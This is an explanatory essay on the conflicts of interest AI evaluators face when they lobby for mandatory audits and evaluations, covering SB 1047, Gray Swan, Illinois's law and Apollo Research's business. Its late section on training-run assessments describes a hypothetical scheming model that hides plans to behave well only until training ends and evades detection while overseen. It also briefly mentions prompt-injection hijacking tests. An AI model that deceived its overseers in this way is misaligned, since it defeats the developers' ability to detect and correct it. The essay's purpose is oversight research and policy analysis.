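# Conflicts of interest when AI evaluators lobby for mandatory evaluations

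## AI evaluators and the two kinds of conflict

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests or examines AI systems, or the safety practices of the companies that develop them. Evaluators range from small non-profits to global accounting firms, and governments run a few of their own. Some also advise legislatures, answer consultations and help to write technical standards, and some argue that the law should require developers to undergo outside testing. Such a law would increase demand for evaluators' work, so an evaluator that recommends it has a conflict of interest. Evaluators often have a second conflict, because they depend on the companies they examine for fees, access or future contracts.

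Suppose a firm charges developers to test their models before release, and its chief executive tells a parliamentary committee drafting an AI law that such tests should be compulsory. She may well be right, and the committee probably invited her because few people know the subject better. But if the members take her advice, her firm will sell more tests, and they can't tell from her evidence alone how much that prospect influenced what she said.

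A real hearing came close to this in January 2026, when the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard three witnesses from private organisations for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI*. The chair began by asking each of them what services they provided and where their money came from. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who runs a consultancy called Good Tech Advisory, said she advises companies on responsible AI and sits on boards. Her recommendations included requiring company boards to have responsible-AI specialists and replacing periodic compliance checks with continuous assurance. Another of the organisations, LawZero, a non-profit funded by donations and government grants, was about to release a safety filter for other developers' models. When a member asked whether developers of foundation models should have specific legal obligations, the chair remarked that the witnesses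 seemed unanimous that they should. None of the three organisations appeared as an evaluator, and nothing in the transcript suggests that anyone said something they didn't believe. Still, some of the recommended rules could bring work to organisations like theirs, and the committee could weigh that because the chair had asked about their services and funding first.

### Evaluations, audits and certificates

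Suppose a developer is ready to release an AI model and wants outsiders to believe that the model won't help an amateur break into a company's network.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Here, outside testers might use the model through the same interface as any paying programmer and spend three weeks trying to get working attack code out of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give a sample conclusion for an exercise of this size: within those three weeks, the testers found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A test like that would miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, and it would miss anything the company chose to hide. (The paper has more than forty authors, several of them on the staff of evaluators, and it urges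 governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. It is therefore a case of the thing under discussion as well as a source on it, though it states that authorship implies no endorsement by anyone's employer.)

An audit examines whether a developer meets stated criteria, such as a law, a standard or its own safety policy. Suppose a developer has publicly promised not to release any model until its own hacking tests are complete and a named committee has signed off. An auditor would read the records, interview staff, perhaps rerun some of the tests, and report whether the company kept the promise. A dangerous model can pass such an audit if the promise was weak. Illinois will require this type of audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* explains that the audit checks whether the developer complies with its own published framework, but doesn't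 assess the model's capabilities or whether its safeguards are adequate.

A certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. The developer might obtain one for its information security and show it to customers. Assurance is the general term for evaluations, audits and certifications that give outsiders grounds for trust, and a mandate is a legal requirement to undergo one of them. The type of assurance a mandate requires affects who gains from it, because audits create work for people who can read governance records and evaluations create work for people who can make models fail.

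People in the field use these words differently. Brundage and colleagues also count measuring an organisation as evaluation, and *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term. The lack of agreement on what counts as good work matters more than the vocabulary. According to the explainer, building evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure is notoriously difficult. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous audit.

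The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had met the same problem two years earlier. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) reports that one respondent to the agency's consultation wanted AI audits to stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question, since auditors might be liable for false assurance. The agency thought that without agreed standards, an audit may have to weigh many factors. The more an evaluator has to weigh, the more its report depends on judgement, which a conflict of interest can bias.

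### Who the evaluators are

Outside evaluators exist largely because developers have a conflict of interest of their own. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and its safety staff may face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. The IEEE, a professional engineering body quoted by NTIA, called self-certification by software developers "a clear conflict of interest". Outside evaluation removes that problem but introduces others, which depend on who the evaluator is.

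Some evaluators, such as METR and Transluce, are non-profits funded by donations and grants. A developer that doesn't pay them can't pressure them by withholding fees, but it can still decide whether they get early or deep access to its models. Donors also have their own views about what is worth testing.

Other evaluators are companies that charge for their work. They include specialist AI testing firms, law firms and penetration testers, the security specialists whom companies hire to attack their own systems. Individuals also do this work. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies.

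Accounting and product-testing firms have moved into AI from older lines of business. UL Solutions, for instance, grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, which showed that manufacturers will pay for a certificate the law doesn't require if buyers avoid products without one. Firms like these can more easily keep any single AI developer to a small share of their revenue. But they may also have consulting to sell to the same client, so Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between assurance and other services.

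Governments also run evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the UK institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Public institutes don't need fees from developers, but they do need developers' cooperation where testing is voluntary, and like any public body they have budgets to defend.

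### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, defined it in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993) as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest might be a patient's welfare or the validity of research, and the secondary interest might be financial gain. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes this definition and raises the worry that companies that sponsor research may influence which questions researchers ask, as well as the answers. The same worry applies to AI.

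An expert committee later refined the wording in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence. "Risk" is weaker than "tends to", and the committee said explicitly that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone. An evaluator therefore has a conflict from the day it signs a contract with a developer it would like to keep as a client, before it has run any tests. Pointing this out does not accuse the evaluator of wrongdoing, but people do take offence. The committee observed that some institutions switch to softer phrases such as "relationships with industry", which it thought was a mistake because they obscure the risk.

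The conflict remains even if, as people usually reply, the person concerned is honest and would never let money affect a finding. People can be influenced without being aware of it, and the committee cites social science research suggesting that even small gifts may affect decisions. The Office of Research Integrity's *RCR Casebook*, a US government teaching text on research conduct, likewise describes researchers who let other interests take precedence "knowingly or unknowingly". Besides, the people who rely on a report can't inspect the writer's motives, and any serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive.

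A better reply is "judge my work and ignore my finances", but most readers can't judge the work, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. This seems especially true of AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators usually work under confidential contracts and that public reports often leave out details of their methods. A legislator reading a two-paragraph summary of a model's test results must rely almost entirely on trust in the tester.

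The National Academies committee regarded most secondary interests as legitimate, within limits. It said the usual focus is on money because financial interests are easier to measure and regulate than others, though not necessarily more corrupting. Nonfinancial interests matter a good deal for evaluators.

Evaluators have an interest in keeping early access to new models, because without it they have less to publish and less to offer. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor might fear losing future work or access even when its payment doesn't depend on the result. Grants matter to a non-profit much as contracts matter to a firm. Status and friendship can also create conflicts. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access close to that of employees. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at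 Newcastle, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

An evaluator can also value influence over policy, apart from any income it brings. *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024), published by Apollo Research when it described itself as a non-profit, reports meetings with officials in the EU, the UK, Singapore, the US and the United Nations over six months.

Conviction is harder to classify. An evaluator may want compulsory testing because it believes that testing prevents disasters, and a wish to prevent disasters doesn't look like a secondary interest. The National Academies committee used a separate term, conflict of obligation, for a clash between two duties that each have a claim to come first. An evaluator might face such a conflict if it had to choose between reporting a result with all its caveats and warning the public in time. But the evaluator also has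 ordinary secondary interests in the staff, budget and standing that a mandate would bring, whether or not its belief is correct.

### The client conflict and the mandate conflict

The client conflict is an evaluator's interest in pleasing the company it evaluates, which could bias its findings about the model or the developer. The mandate conflict is an evaluator's interest in laws or standards that increase its influence or demand for its services. This interest could most directly bias its advice to lawmakers and standards bodies about how much testing to require, who must undergo it, and who should do it.

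Either conflict can exist without the other. If a public fund paid evaluators for every test, the client conflict would weaken because the developer would no longer control the fee, but evaluators would still gain from a law that required more tests. An evaluator that never lobbies can still have a severe client conflict. Most safeguards in other professions target the client conflict, and so does Illinois's new law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither developer nor auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

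The two conflicts can also give an evaluator opposite incentives over the same evidence. Suppose the testers in the hacking example get working attack code from the model in three attempts out of forty, each time after an expert has coached it. They could honestly describe this either as a limited ability that existing safeguards can handle or as an early warning. The client conflict favours the milder description, because the developer wants to release the model and will soon choose a tester for the next one. A month later, a legislative committee asks the same evaluator whether tests should be compulsory. The mandate conflict now favours calling the result an early warning and advising that the law require more tests, more often, from testers with the right qualifications.

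The two conflicts won't necessarily cancel out, because they involve different decisions and audiences, and an evaluator could give in to both. The result would be a law that requires many tests, carried out by organisations with reason to be lenient with whoever they are testing.

The two kinds of conflict are not always opposed, since a developer may want the mandate too. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. An evaluator that lobbies for the bill risks little with OpenAI. If another developer opposed the bill, an evaluator that needed access from that developer would have a reason to keep quiet, and the client conflict would then work against the campaign for a mandate.

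A mandate conflict is also no evidence for or against the mandate itself. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025), an article by two Harvard law graduates, argues for government-mandated audits under public oversight, and NTIA concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. Neither the graduates nor NTIA was selling audits. Evaluators also sometimes give advice that limits their own importance. The first position on Apollo Research's policy list is that evaluations alone cannot assure safety, though the same list calls for supporting outside evaluators and eventually certifying them. A legislator who dismissed all of this because of its source would lose some of the best-informed advice available.

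Most of the mandates in question are not yet in force, and at the end of 2026 an American frontier developer that lets outsiders audit it still does so by choice. Illinois has passed a law requiring large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to undergo independent audits from 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The frontier laws of California and New York contain no such requirement (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). In Congress, no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). EU product law already requires outside certification for some products that contain AI, including many medical devices.

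## What evaluators gain from a legal requirement

When audits are voluntary, a developer that finds the price too high or the auditor too inquisitive can test its own models and publish the results instead. Once the law requires an outside audit, the developer can still negotiate and compare auditors, but it has to hire one. Demand therefore becomes less elastic, meaning that a higher price deters fewer buyers.

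This applies to the market as a whole, and a single evaluator still has competitors. If twenty firms are allowed to do the work, competition may keep fees close to what they were before, but if only three are, each can charge much more because developers have to hire one of them. Penalties also loosely limit prices. According to Latham & Watkins, fines under Illinois's frontier law can't exceed $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer considering only money would rather pay the fine than buy a more expensive audit, though a lawsuit from the attorney general would also hurt its reputation.

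Legislators know that mandates create markets for the services they require. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill that became the state's frontier AI law, describes an amendment requiring annual audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow to meet the demand. The legislature later dropped the audit requirement.

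### How much a mandate could be worth

A simple formula gives the size of the market:

yearly demand = covered developers × audits per developer per year × price per audit

The figures below are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates.

| Version of the law | Covered developers | Audits per developer | Price per audit | Yearly demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 6 | 1 | $1 million | $6 million |
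| Broad | 40 | 2 | $1 million | $80 million |
| Broad, with deeper audits | 40 | 2 | $3 million | $240 million |

Passing the narrow law creates at most $6 million of new business a year, and only $2 million if four of the six developers were already buying audits. Moving from the narrow law to the broadest one adds $234 million. The details of a law can therefore matter more to evaluators than whether it passes at all. Those details also get less attention, since newspapers report that a state has passed an AI bill but seldom explain how it defines a covered developer.

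An evaluator's revenue depends on its share of the market as well as the market's size. Under the narrow law, a firm with half the market takes in $3 million. The broad law creates a market thirteen times as large, but if it attracts dozens of new competitors and the firm's share falls to 3%, the firm takes in $2.4 million. An established evaluator could therefore earn more under a narrow law with strict entry rules than under a broad law that lets anyone in.

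Few real prices are public, because evaluators usually work under confidential contracts. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a model), supplied free by OpenAI, to investigate OpenAI's "Hugging Face incident", an attack that involved OpenAI's own agents. That figure leaves out staff time, and an investigation after an incident isn't a routine audit. Still, it makes a price of $1 million for a thorough examination look plausible.

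Official cost estimates for a bill cover the state's costs but not what developers would pay auditors. When SB 53 still contained its audit requirement, the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. A separate bill, AB 1405, would have set up a public register of AI auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, so running the register could have cost the state as much as the narrow market in the table is worth.

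A third Californian bill, AB 1018, would require outside audits of certain automated decision systems, a much larger class than frontier models. In the California Legislature's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)*, the State Water Board predicts costs that would probably reach millions of dollars a year and objects that the definition could cover Excel workbooks. CalChamber's *Vote No on AB 1018* (2025), a leaflet from the bill's opponents, cites an official estimate of nearly $80 million across four other state bodies. These sums cover far more than audit fees, and the leaflet was meant to alarm legislators, but they suggest how quickly the first number in the formula can grow when a definition is loose.

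### When demand grows faster than the supply of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

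If we also assume that the total is 300 people and each costs $300,000 a year to employ, the whole workforce costs $90 million a year. The largest market in the table would need more than two and a half times as much labour, even if firms could hire every government tester. New firms would have to fill the gap quickly, and some of them would do poor work.

The paper itself warns that a legal threshold has to strike a balance between stimulating demand and encouraging auditors to "churn out" low-quality audits. Asking for more than auditors can supply "encourages corner-cutting", and the paper concedes that market analysis and quality standards would at best reduce this tension. According to the paper, auditors could soon cover most frontier developers at the lower levels of scrutiny, but not at the highest.

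Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for frontier AI auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that demand must grow fast enough to reduce risks, but not so fast that auditors produce "zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and turn a profit. The warning is somewhat more credible because it comes from someone who wants the market to grow. But the paper's remedy, that AI companies, philanthropists and others fund studies of audit quality, would also bring work to organisations like AVERI. Brundage expects AVERI to do some of these checks on auditors itself.

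### Details that move money and influence

Illinois requires audits only from developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The Californian committee that wanted audits from 2030 had proposed a $100 million revenue threshold. The EU's AI Act by default treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Illinois's threshold, as posing systemic risk. Lower thresholds would tend to bring evaluators more customers, including smaller developers that may be less able to pay.

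Thresholds go out of date too. Brundage and colleagues give the example of rules that count only the computing used in initial training, even though later training and the computing used to run the model have become more important. They want thresholds that can change as the technology does. That seems sensible to me as engineering, but changeable thresholds also give evaluators and developers a reason to keep lobbying after the law has passed.

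Evaluators' gains depend as much on how often audits happen as on who must have them. Illinois requires one a year. Brundage and colleagues point out that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. They recommend combining periodic deep assessments with reviews after major releases or incidents and continuous automated monitoring. The technical case for this is strong. It would also turn a yearly sale into something like a subscription, and a developer would find it hard to replace an auditor whose monitoring tools were already running on its systems. The number of audits also depends on whether one report can satisfy several governments. A policy memo, *AI Audits*, argues that a developer could meet two proposed state audit laws and the EU's code of practice with a single set of documents and one audit a year. This would save developers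 money and reduce the number of audits evaluators sell.

Deeper access raises the price of an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, the next requires more confidential information and a look at the whole company, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Writing the second level into a bill instead of the first would mean more hours of more expensive work. Access is also valuable in itself, because evaluators learn things from a developer's internal records that few outsiders know. Illinois entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

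Rules about who may audit can both protect the public and shut out competitors. A developer that wants a clean report has a reason to hire an unskilled tester, who will find nothing wrong with a dangerous model, so there is a good argument for a minimum standard. Illinois asks for "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expect the competence and independence rules to shrink the pool of auditors considerably in the short term, since financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

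Small differences in a bill's wording can affect who gets the work. A Michigan bill would require auditors to have experts in both corporate compliance and model safety, and an earlier Illinois bill asked for a "reputable" auditor. *AI Audits* concludes that the best fit for both bills is a Big Four accounting firm as lead auditor, with a specialist AI evaluator as its subcontractor. The accounting firm would sign the report and hold the client relationship, while the evaluator would test the models.

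The argument over California's AB 1405 shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. The bill would have required auditors to enrol, pay a fee and submit a description of their methods. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce complained both that the bill lacked meaningful professional requirements and that it would create anti-competitive burdens. Stricter requirements would have answered the first complaint but added to the burdens. The state's Board of Accountancy objected that the bill would create inconsistencies in who could perform audits. The board may have been right, but accountants would also gain from a rule that reserved the work for people with their training.

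A useful test of a qualification rule is whether a capable newcomer could satisfy it. A good new two-person firm could pass an exam that involved finding flaws an examiner had planted in a model. A rule requiring five years' experience of auditing frontier developers would exclude that firm but admit a mediocre incumbent.

Laws can also favour particular methods. Cooley notes that Illinois auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and AB 1405 would have required "widely recognized industry standards". Since the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, the inventors of whichever method regulators accept will have a head start and can sell training and software to everyone else. Governments gave credit rating agencies a similar advantage when they wrote ratings into financial regulation.

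Liability rules affect evaluators' costs. Auditors have much less money than the developers they examine, and one large lawsuit could ruin them. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, and recommend limited legal protection for those who follow established practice. Such protection would make audits cheaper to supply, but an auditor that can't be sued has less reason to be careful. SB 53 as it stood in August 2025 instead exposed auditors to penalties, with a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation, compared with up to $10 million for a developer.

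Some proposals would instead shield developers from lawsuits if they undergo an audit. This could create a lot of demand for audits without a mandate, because developers would get legal protection along with the report. It would also make shallow audits very attractive to them. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing" in this way.

### What non-profits gain

A mandate can help even a non-profit evaluator win grants. Donors like to fund work that governments are about to rely on, and an evaluator can tell them that a new law needs trained auditors and better tests. A legal right of access could be more valuable than the money, because evaluators now depend on developers' goodwill for access. Under the Illinois law, a developer would still choose its auditor, but the auditor could then demand documents that it could only request in a voluntary evaluation.

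A mandate also gives evaluators authority. Officials will need people to write guidance, train inspectors and sit on oversight boards, so a small non-profit with relevant experience could shape the rules for an industry hundreds of times its size.

Some non-profit evaluators could be worse off under a legal requirement, however. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators now choose projects partly by how risky a system is and how much they expect to learn from testing it. Compulsory audits would fill their time with routine checks or, if they declined that work, let large accounting firms take over the field. Donors might also decide that developers' fees had made grants unnecessary.

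### Three theories about who gets the law they want

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. If a law requiring evaluations would bring a dozen evaluators $80 million a year between them, each has good reason to hire a lobbyist. If a hundred million users each pay 80 cents a year more for their subscriptions to cover this, none has much reason to lobby against it. The law may therefore pass even if it is wasteful.

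This fits frontier AI only in part, because the companies that would pay first are few, very rich and able to afford their own lobbyists. By Olson's reasoning, they should organise at least as well as the evaluators. The public may be the least organised group, since each person gains only a slightly smaller chance of being caught in a disaster. If so, too little auditing is more likely than too much.

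In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler proposed that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by using licensing to keep out newcomers. For evaluators, the theory is a reason to examine the rules on who qualifies to perform evaluations. But almost any law benefits some industry, so the theory can be used to blame an industry for almost any law. Showing that evaluators would profit from a clause doesn't show that they obtained it, or that the clause is bad. Better evidence would be a record of evaluators asking for a provision that raised their income without improving the audits.

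The economist Bruce Yandle described a common alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists publicly argued on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, and bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. In AI, people who fear a catastrophe and firms that sell audits can likewise support the same bill without ever meeting.

The comparison is less exact here because one evaluator can have both moral and financial motives. The theory is most useful for examining details. People with a moral aim may be satisfied once a bill requires independent audits, while those who profit have a reason to stay involved as the definitions are drafted.

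### What developers want

Developers have many reasons to oppose mandates besides the fee. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could guide regulators by exposing weak governance and become evidence in a lawsuit. Companies also object to complying with a different law in each state. These objections have had results. According to *AI Audits*, an amendment of 2 September 2025 removed SB 53's audit requirement, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

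The industry doesn't always act together. The same centre describes a fierce technology lobby in Illinois that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. According to Brundage and colleagues, both companies already had ongoing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore have to change less under a mandate than some of their rivals would.

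The same audit also takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $1 million audit takes 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, 0.2% for one at Illinois's $500 million threshold, and 1% for one at the $100 million threshold once proposed in California. A large developer could support a mandate partly because it would burden smaller competitors more. It could also support one because it believes in outside testing, or because an accident at a careless rival would damage the whole industry, and its public position would look the same in each case.

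Even a developer that accepts a mandate will probably disagree with evaluators about its terms. The developer would want many firms to qualify, so that they compete on price, and a narrow yearly audit of whether it kept its own promises. Evaluators would earn more from deeper and more frequent audits by fewer qualified firms. But both would welcome protection from lawsuits, and the people who might later need to sue are unlikely to take part in the negotiations.

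## Evaluators and their allies in campaigns for compulsory evaluation

Evaluators seldom campaign alone for mandates. Much of the lobbying is done by safety non-profits, consumer groups and think tanks that do no testing themselves, but some of these groups share founders, donors or advisers with evaluators. In 2024, one such link started a public argument over SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent AI from causing catastrophes.

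### The dispute over SB 1047

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. In the version the legislature passed that August, the developer of such a model would have had to write a safety plan and assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm. From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have reported whether the developer was complying with the bill, listed any failures and assessed the developer's internal controls. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted copy of the report.

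Three organisations co-sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop it and campaigned for it. They were the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that researches AI risks, worked through a lobbying arm. The arm's senior policy counsel told Pirate Wires (2024), a publication on technology and politics, that the Center had created the arm partly because Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced the bill, had approached the Center.

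Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, also had a stake in Gray Swan, a start-up that sells security tools for AI systems. Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024, while the bill was still before the legislature. Three days later, Pirate Wires reported the connection and wrote that one of the bill's co-sponsors "could have a significant conflict of interest", because Gray Swan's tools seemed well placed to provide the auditing data the bill would require.

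Hendrycks clearly had a conflict of interest, since his organisation was lobbying for a law that might make his shares more valuable. Showing that the shares influenced the bill is much harder, because he had other reasons to want it. In May 2023, more than a year before Gray Swan's launch, his Center organised a widely signed public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it had no position on SB 1047 and that its products "are not and will not be designed to satisfy" the bill's auditing requirements. It also said, "We are not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company." This answers only part of the allegation, because a company can profit from an audit law without auditing anyone. A developer expecting an audit might buy attack tools beforehand so that it has test results to show, and Gray Swan could therefore sell more products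 without designing them to satisfy the bill.

The same statement announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The statement calls him an adviser throughout, but Pirate Wires called him a co-founder. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that critics objected to him as an investor. These descriptions can all be true, but a co-founder usually has more say in a company's plans than an adviser.

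Divestment removed Hendrycks's direct financial interest, so he would have earned nothing if the bill had passed and Gray Swan's sales had doubled. Astral Codex Ten, which drew on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill, says that he gave away about $20 million in AI company equity after opponents used it against him. If that figure is roughly right, it is good evidence that he cared more about the bill than the money.

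Hendrycks still had other interests after he divested. He still advised the company, and the colleagues he advised still owned shares in it. His Center would have gained standing from a law it had helped to write, and standing matters to an organisation that depends on grants. Pirate Wires put the Center's funding from one donor, Open Philanthropy, at around $10 million. Divesting also couldn't undo any influence the stake may have had on the drafting before July. Hendrycks was also an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, for a salary of $1 a year, while xAI was supporting a bill that would have regulated it.

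The legislature passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In the part of his veto letter that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The dispute over Gray Swan may have lost the campaign some goodwill, but Newsom did not give it as his reason for the veto.

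In November 2024 Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers. The post, he told Goldman, paid $12 a year and carried no equity, which fit his policy of keeping such ties but refusing the money.

Gray Swan has moved closer to evaluation. By late 2025 it was selling software that attacks a customer's AI system to find weaknesses, along with filters that block such attacks. It also ran public competitions in which people try to make models misbehave. That November, Anthropic used a Gray Swan test to compare how easily hidden instructions could hijack its Claude Opus 4.5 model and rival models. None of this is compliance auditing in the sense of the 2024 statement, but a law that required evaluations of frontier models, rather than audits of paperwork, could bring the company a lot of work. Gray Swan may also have a client conflict, because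 its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024.

SB 1047's sponsors have kept campaigning. On 16 September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a letter to the leaders of the US Senate saying that auditing of AI models "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". Its twenty signatories include the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and both of the other SB 1047 sponsors (ARI, 2026). Most of the twenty, such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause, have no AI tests to sell. The clearest exception is FAR.AI, a non-profit research group that looks for weaknesses in leading models. The list therefore gives little support to the theory that evaluators invented the demand for mandates.

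### Apollo Research and the market it wants to shape

Apollo Research, founded in 2023, tests whether AI models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It sells evaluations to frontier developers. Apollo was a non-profit when it took its policy positions in 2024, but on 20 January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may make a profit but also has a public purpose written into its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). It said that as a non-profit it would struggle to meet "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations.

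The announcement is unusually open about commercial ambition. Apollo expects frontier AI safety to become a large market and writes, "We actively intend to build out and shape this market." It has raised money in a round led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a product team whose first tools monitor AI coding agents. Shaping the market could mean selling new products rather than lobbying, but Apollo also employs a chief governance officer, advises governments and develops policy recommendations. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it described an office that would help develop policy on government procurement and US national security, and it planned to hire more policy staff.

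Apollo's change from a non-profit to a company with investors strengthens the mandate conflict. A new law could already bring the non-profit's staff larger budgets and more influence, but now it would also make investors' shares more valuable. Apollo has taken some precautions, including keeping the product team separate and funding its governance work partly from philanthropy, so that the policy staff depend less on sales. It also reserved board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. A mission director could object if Apollo's policy advice began to follow its sales plans, but one such director on a three-person board could be outvoted.

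*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is the proposal that most clearly shows the overlap between Apollo's advice and its business. Outside evaluators usually test a finished or nearly finished model. Apollo argues that they should also examine how the model was trained.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during the weeks or months of training. Suppose a model's written reasoning in the third week shows it planning to behave well only until training ends. The developer notices and trains it on examples of nicer-sounding reasoning, and by the sixth week the plans no longer appear. The model may have abandoned them, or it may have learned not to write them down. A tester who sees only the final version has no record of the third week and would struggle to tell which had happened.

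Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection in the final checkpoint only if two conditions hold. It must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing visibly wrong while the developer has effective oversight, and its reasoning must be too obscure for anyone to work out what it would do in other situations. If both conditions hold, the only evidence of scheming may come from earlier in training.

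Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment. In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests intermediate checkpoints or sends the developer tests to run on them. In a data inspection, the evaluator looks at what the model learned from and which behaviour earned it rewards. In a process review, the developer logs each problem it saw during training and how it responded, so an outsider can judge whether it fixed the cause or only trained away the symptom. Apollo expects developers' secrets to hinder process reviews much less than data inspections.

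Apollo discloses its interest clearly, saying twice in the post that it intends to carry out such assessments itself. It argues that outsiders should do the work because developers have little commercial reason to look for problems that don't harm the product, and the public has no reason to trust developers' word on matters they can't disclose. It adds that an outside specialist can spread the cost of its expertise over several developers, but only if third-party assessments "become the norm". That is true, and it also means that Apollo needs more customers to provide this advantage.

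Much of the case depends on whether scheming is easier to detect during training than afterwards. Apollo says it is "very uncertain" about this but thinks it likely, and argues that even a plausible case would justify starting the practice. Legislators should probably examine that argument most closely, because many expensive tests would meet such a low standard. Apollo also concedes that nobody yet knows how to test for scheming correctly, even with perfect access. It proposes building up slowly through pilot projects, starting with old training runs whose secrets matter less.

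Some details suggest that Apollo is doing more than advertising its services. It doubts one obvious selling point, that its assessments would help developers find bugs and save money, because developers know their own systems better than any outsider. It says that different assessments may need different evaluators, and that developers should start running the simplest tests on their own checkpoints right away. It also doesn't ask for a mandate. Apollo says in a footnote that regulation could in principle make the assessments compulsory, but that it doesn't expect this to happen in time. In the main text, it only asks policymakers to start thinking about how to put the assessments into practice.

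Elsewhere, Apollo Research has linked its technical case more directly to existing law. In a May 2026 paper, it argued that without deeper access, outsiders may soon be unable to verify developers' safety claims about loss of control, which could undermine the EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York. When the US House passed the annual defence bill in December 2025, Apollo Research reviewed seven of the bill's AI provisions and explained how they related to its own work, much as a technology company's government relations department would.

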